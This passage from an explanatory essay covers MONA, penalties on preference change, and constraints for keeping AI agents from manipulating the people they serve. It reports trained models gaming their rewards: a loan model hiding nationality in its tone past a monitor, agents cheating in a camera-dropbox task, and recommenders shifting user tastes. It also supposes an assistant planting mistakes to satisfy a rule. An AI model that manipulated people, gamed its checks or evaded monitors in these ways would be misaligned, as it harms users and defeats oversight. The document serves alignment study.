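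None of these experiments included a person whose habits or tastes changed. A variant of the loan experiment comes closest. The researchers gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and used the result of the copy's decision as the approval, instead of asking an overseer to predict how useful the application would be. The model being trained learned once again to hide nationality in its tone, which swayed the copy. So the incentive to influence another decision-maker returned once approval depended on what that decision-maker did.

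An overseer will sometimes mispredict how people will change. The natural way to improve these predictions is to show the overseer how people responded to the agent's actions, but if those responses then determine the overseer's approval, the agent can again earn approval by influencing people.

The overseer also has to decide which kinds of influence to approve. A recommender that counted only the next click would show a cat post, which has a 0.5 chance of being clicked, rather than a panda post, which has a 0.4 chance. If the overseer also gave credit for later clicks, the first panda post would be worth another 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and the recommender would show pandas. The overseer must recognise this as manipulation and withhold the credit. Doing so is easier than specifying desirable tastes in advance, but it requires the same kind of judgement.

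Heath (2026) examined where approvals come from, using the grid with the camera, in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original work's released results, a neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of runs. A network trained with ideal approvals never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs. Heath replaced the ideal approvals with two learned models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. In the best run with adjusted probabilities, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

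This is weak evidence that learned approvals are safe, because an agent that rarely does anything useful has had little chance to find the cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the poor performance to too little training.

Even with good approvals, an agent trained with the method in *MONA* can gain by manipulating people within a single step, including by making the overseer think well of its actions. *MONA* doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, for which it favors better monitoring. The method is intended for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

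### Penalising induced changes

A penalty lets the agent foresee its influence but lowers its score for using it. Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender whose objective added two terms to ordinary engagement. One valued the user's chosen items by the user's initial preferences, and the other valued them by the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. All three terms had equal weight. The recommender scores highest by offering items that would also have appealed to the user without its influence.

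The researchers tested this on simulated users over 10 interactions. They had deliberately set up the simulation so that users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, which gave a long-sighted recommender a reason to move people towards those preferences. These are the results when it learned from the simulated users directly:

| Total value of the items chosen | Without penalty | With penalty |
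|---|---|---|
| By the user's preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the user's initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalised recommender lost about 30% of engagement. Its higher sum is less impressive than it looks, since it was trained to maximise that sum. The results with a learned user model are more informative, because a real service would have to train its recommender on a model of its users. When the researchers used a model learned from past clicks, the penalised recommender still reached a sum of 15.52 with the simulated users themselves, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it predicted a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised, manipulative recommender, more than twice the true value.

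Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty works only if it is large enough to outweigh what the agent gains by influencing the user. In the panda example, the five panda posts get about 1.03 more clicks than the cat posts and change the user's mind 40% of the time, so the penalty for each changed mind must exceed about 2.6 clicks. If the site had 50 posts to show, the pandas would get 20 clicks and the cats about 1, and the penalty would have to exceed 47. A one-off penalty that works in a short trial could therefore fail in a long deployment. Carroll and colleagues' version partly avoids this problem because its extra terms apply at every step.

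A penalty strong enough to work also discourages welcome changes and rewards the recommender for holding people near the baseline. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static. Designers also still have to estimate how the person would have developed without the agent. A bad estimate makes the agent penalise the wrong changes, though it no longer makes the agent mispredict the person. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines partly to hedge against errors in either one.

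### Requiring people to develop as they would have

The strictest correction turns the penalty into a rule. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* has the agent maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind at step $t$, $R_{\theta_t}$ is how they judge what happens at that step, $\xi^\theta$ is the full sequence of these states, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The agent may do whatever the person values at the time, as long as every possible course of their development remains exactly as likely as if the agent had done nothing. If the agent meets this condition, the actual person and the counterfactual person respond alike, so there is no gap.

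In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is then the only optimal policy. The examples are tiny and were chosen to expose problems, so they can't show how often this would happen in practice. But the reason applies widely, because most useful help changes people a little and the rule allows no change. The drafting assistant couldn't write any letters, because each good draft weakens the habit of checking. A looser rule that let the checking rate fall by 0.2 would allow four letters.

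The assistant might also comply with the rule by planting mistakes. Its user checks less because the checks find nothing wrong, so finding mistakes could keep the user vigilant. The rule covers only how the user develops, not how the assistant brings that about.

It also excludes influence that people want, which the paper notes may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The paper therefore proposes an alternative rule that allows influence if the outcome is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person could come to hold. Under this rule, a patient who would be glad of the change both before and after it could receive help. But the rule can be just as restrictive when the standards conflict. Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories before he becomes a believer and always wants to see them afterwards, so only inaction satisfies both standards.

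### The case for accepting the gap

Every option that lets an agent foresee its influence on people, and act on what it foresees, leaves it some reason to use that influence or to hold people in place. Designers may prefer an agent that makes mistakes about people to one that has such a reason. The drafting example puts a price on this choice:

| Assistant | Alarming notes in 50 drafts | Total cost |
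|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, plans all 50 drafts | 16 | 52 |
| Accurate model, plans one draft at a time | 9 | 55 |
| Path-specific, person projected afresh at each draft | 0 | 94 |
| Path-specific, person frozen at the start | 0 | 167 |

If the designers project the user afresh, removing the motive gives up about 42, exactly what the agent saved by frightening the user. Most of the further loss in the last row comes from using an outdated model, which the designers can avoid. The false forecast would cause a larger loss in tasks where early steps help only if later ones go as planned.

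Mistakes of this kind are also easier to detect than manipulation. A supervisor can count the errors in letters and compare them with the forecast. In the loan experiment, by contrast, the model with ordinary training received almost no penalties from the monitor while using nationality in its decisions. *MONA* compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, because the behaviour that the monitor can't see survives. An agent that gains nothing by influencing people has no incentive to manipulate them in ways the monitor can't see.

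The argument is strongest where the delicate state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that, besides political beliefs, stable states may include systems that designers can isolate, such as the machinery that issues a reward. The argument is also stronger for short tasks, because people have little time to change. Even the assistant with the frozen model makes the right choice for the first eight drafts.

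### The case against accepting it

An agent can do harm without having a motive to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that most systems that work with people will change them, whether or not anyone intends it, and that leaving this influence out of the model does more harm than good. It compares this to trying to make an algorithm fair by hiding people's race or sex from it, which often fails because other data carry the same information.

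Carroll and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. In their simulation, a recommender that optimised only for the next click had no reason to change users for later gain, but it still pushed them in the same direction as the long-sighted recommender, though less strongly. Judged by users' initial preferences, its choices scored 1.99, compared with −0.08 for the long-sighted recommender and 6.21 for the penalised one. Removing the long-term motive therefore prevented only part of the shift, and the best-scoring recommender had learned to take its influence into account. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because only the penalised recommender was trained on this measure. The short-sighted one also had no path-specific objective, although the drift in Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation suggests that such an objective wouldn't have prevented the problem.

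The designs discussed here reduce one risk by increasing another. Holtman distinguishes the risk that an agent mispredicts the results of its actions from the risk that it has the wrong goal, and he is mainly concerned with the second. A path-specific objective reduces the damage from a badly specified goal by making the agent mispredict its effects on people. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which risk grows faster as agents become more capable. Deliberate manipulation probably becomes much more effective, because a better planner finds more weak points in a person's judgement. But a more capable agent also does more, so its side effects grow too.

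Indifference can also cause harm that designers could easily avoid. Suppose two articles would interest a user equally, but one of them would make the user more extreme. An agent with a path-specific objective gives both the same score, so it might pick either. Its designers could use the accurate model only to break such ties, in favour of the plan that changes people less. The agent would then have a reason to keep people near the baseline, but would never sacrifice its main goal to do so.

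A tie-break would not change the agent's choice in Farquhar and colleagues' example, because the article that would radicalise the user is also the most interesting one. To stop the agent from choosing it, the designers would have to decide how much of the user's interest to give up to prevent radicalisation, a decision that a path-specific objective was supposed to spare them.
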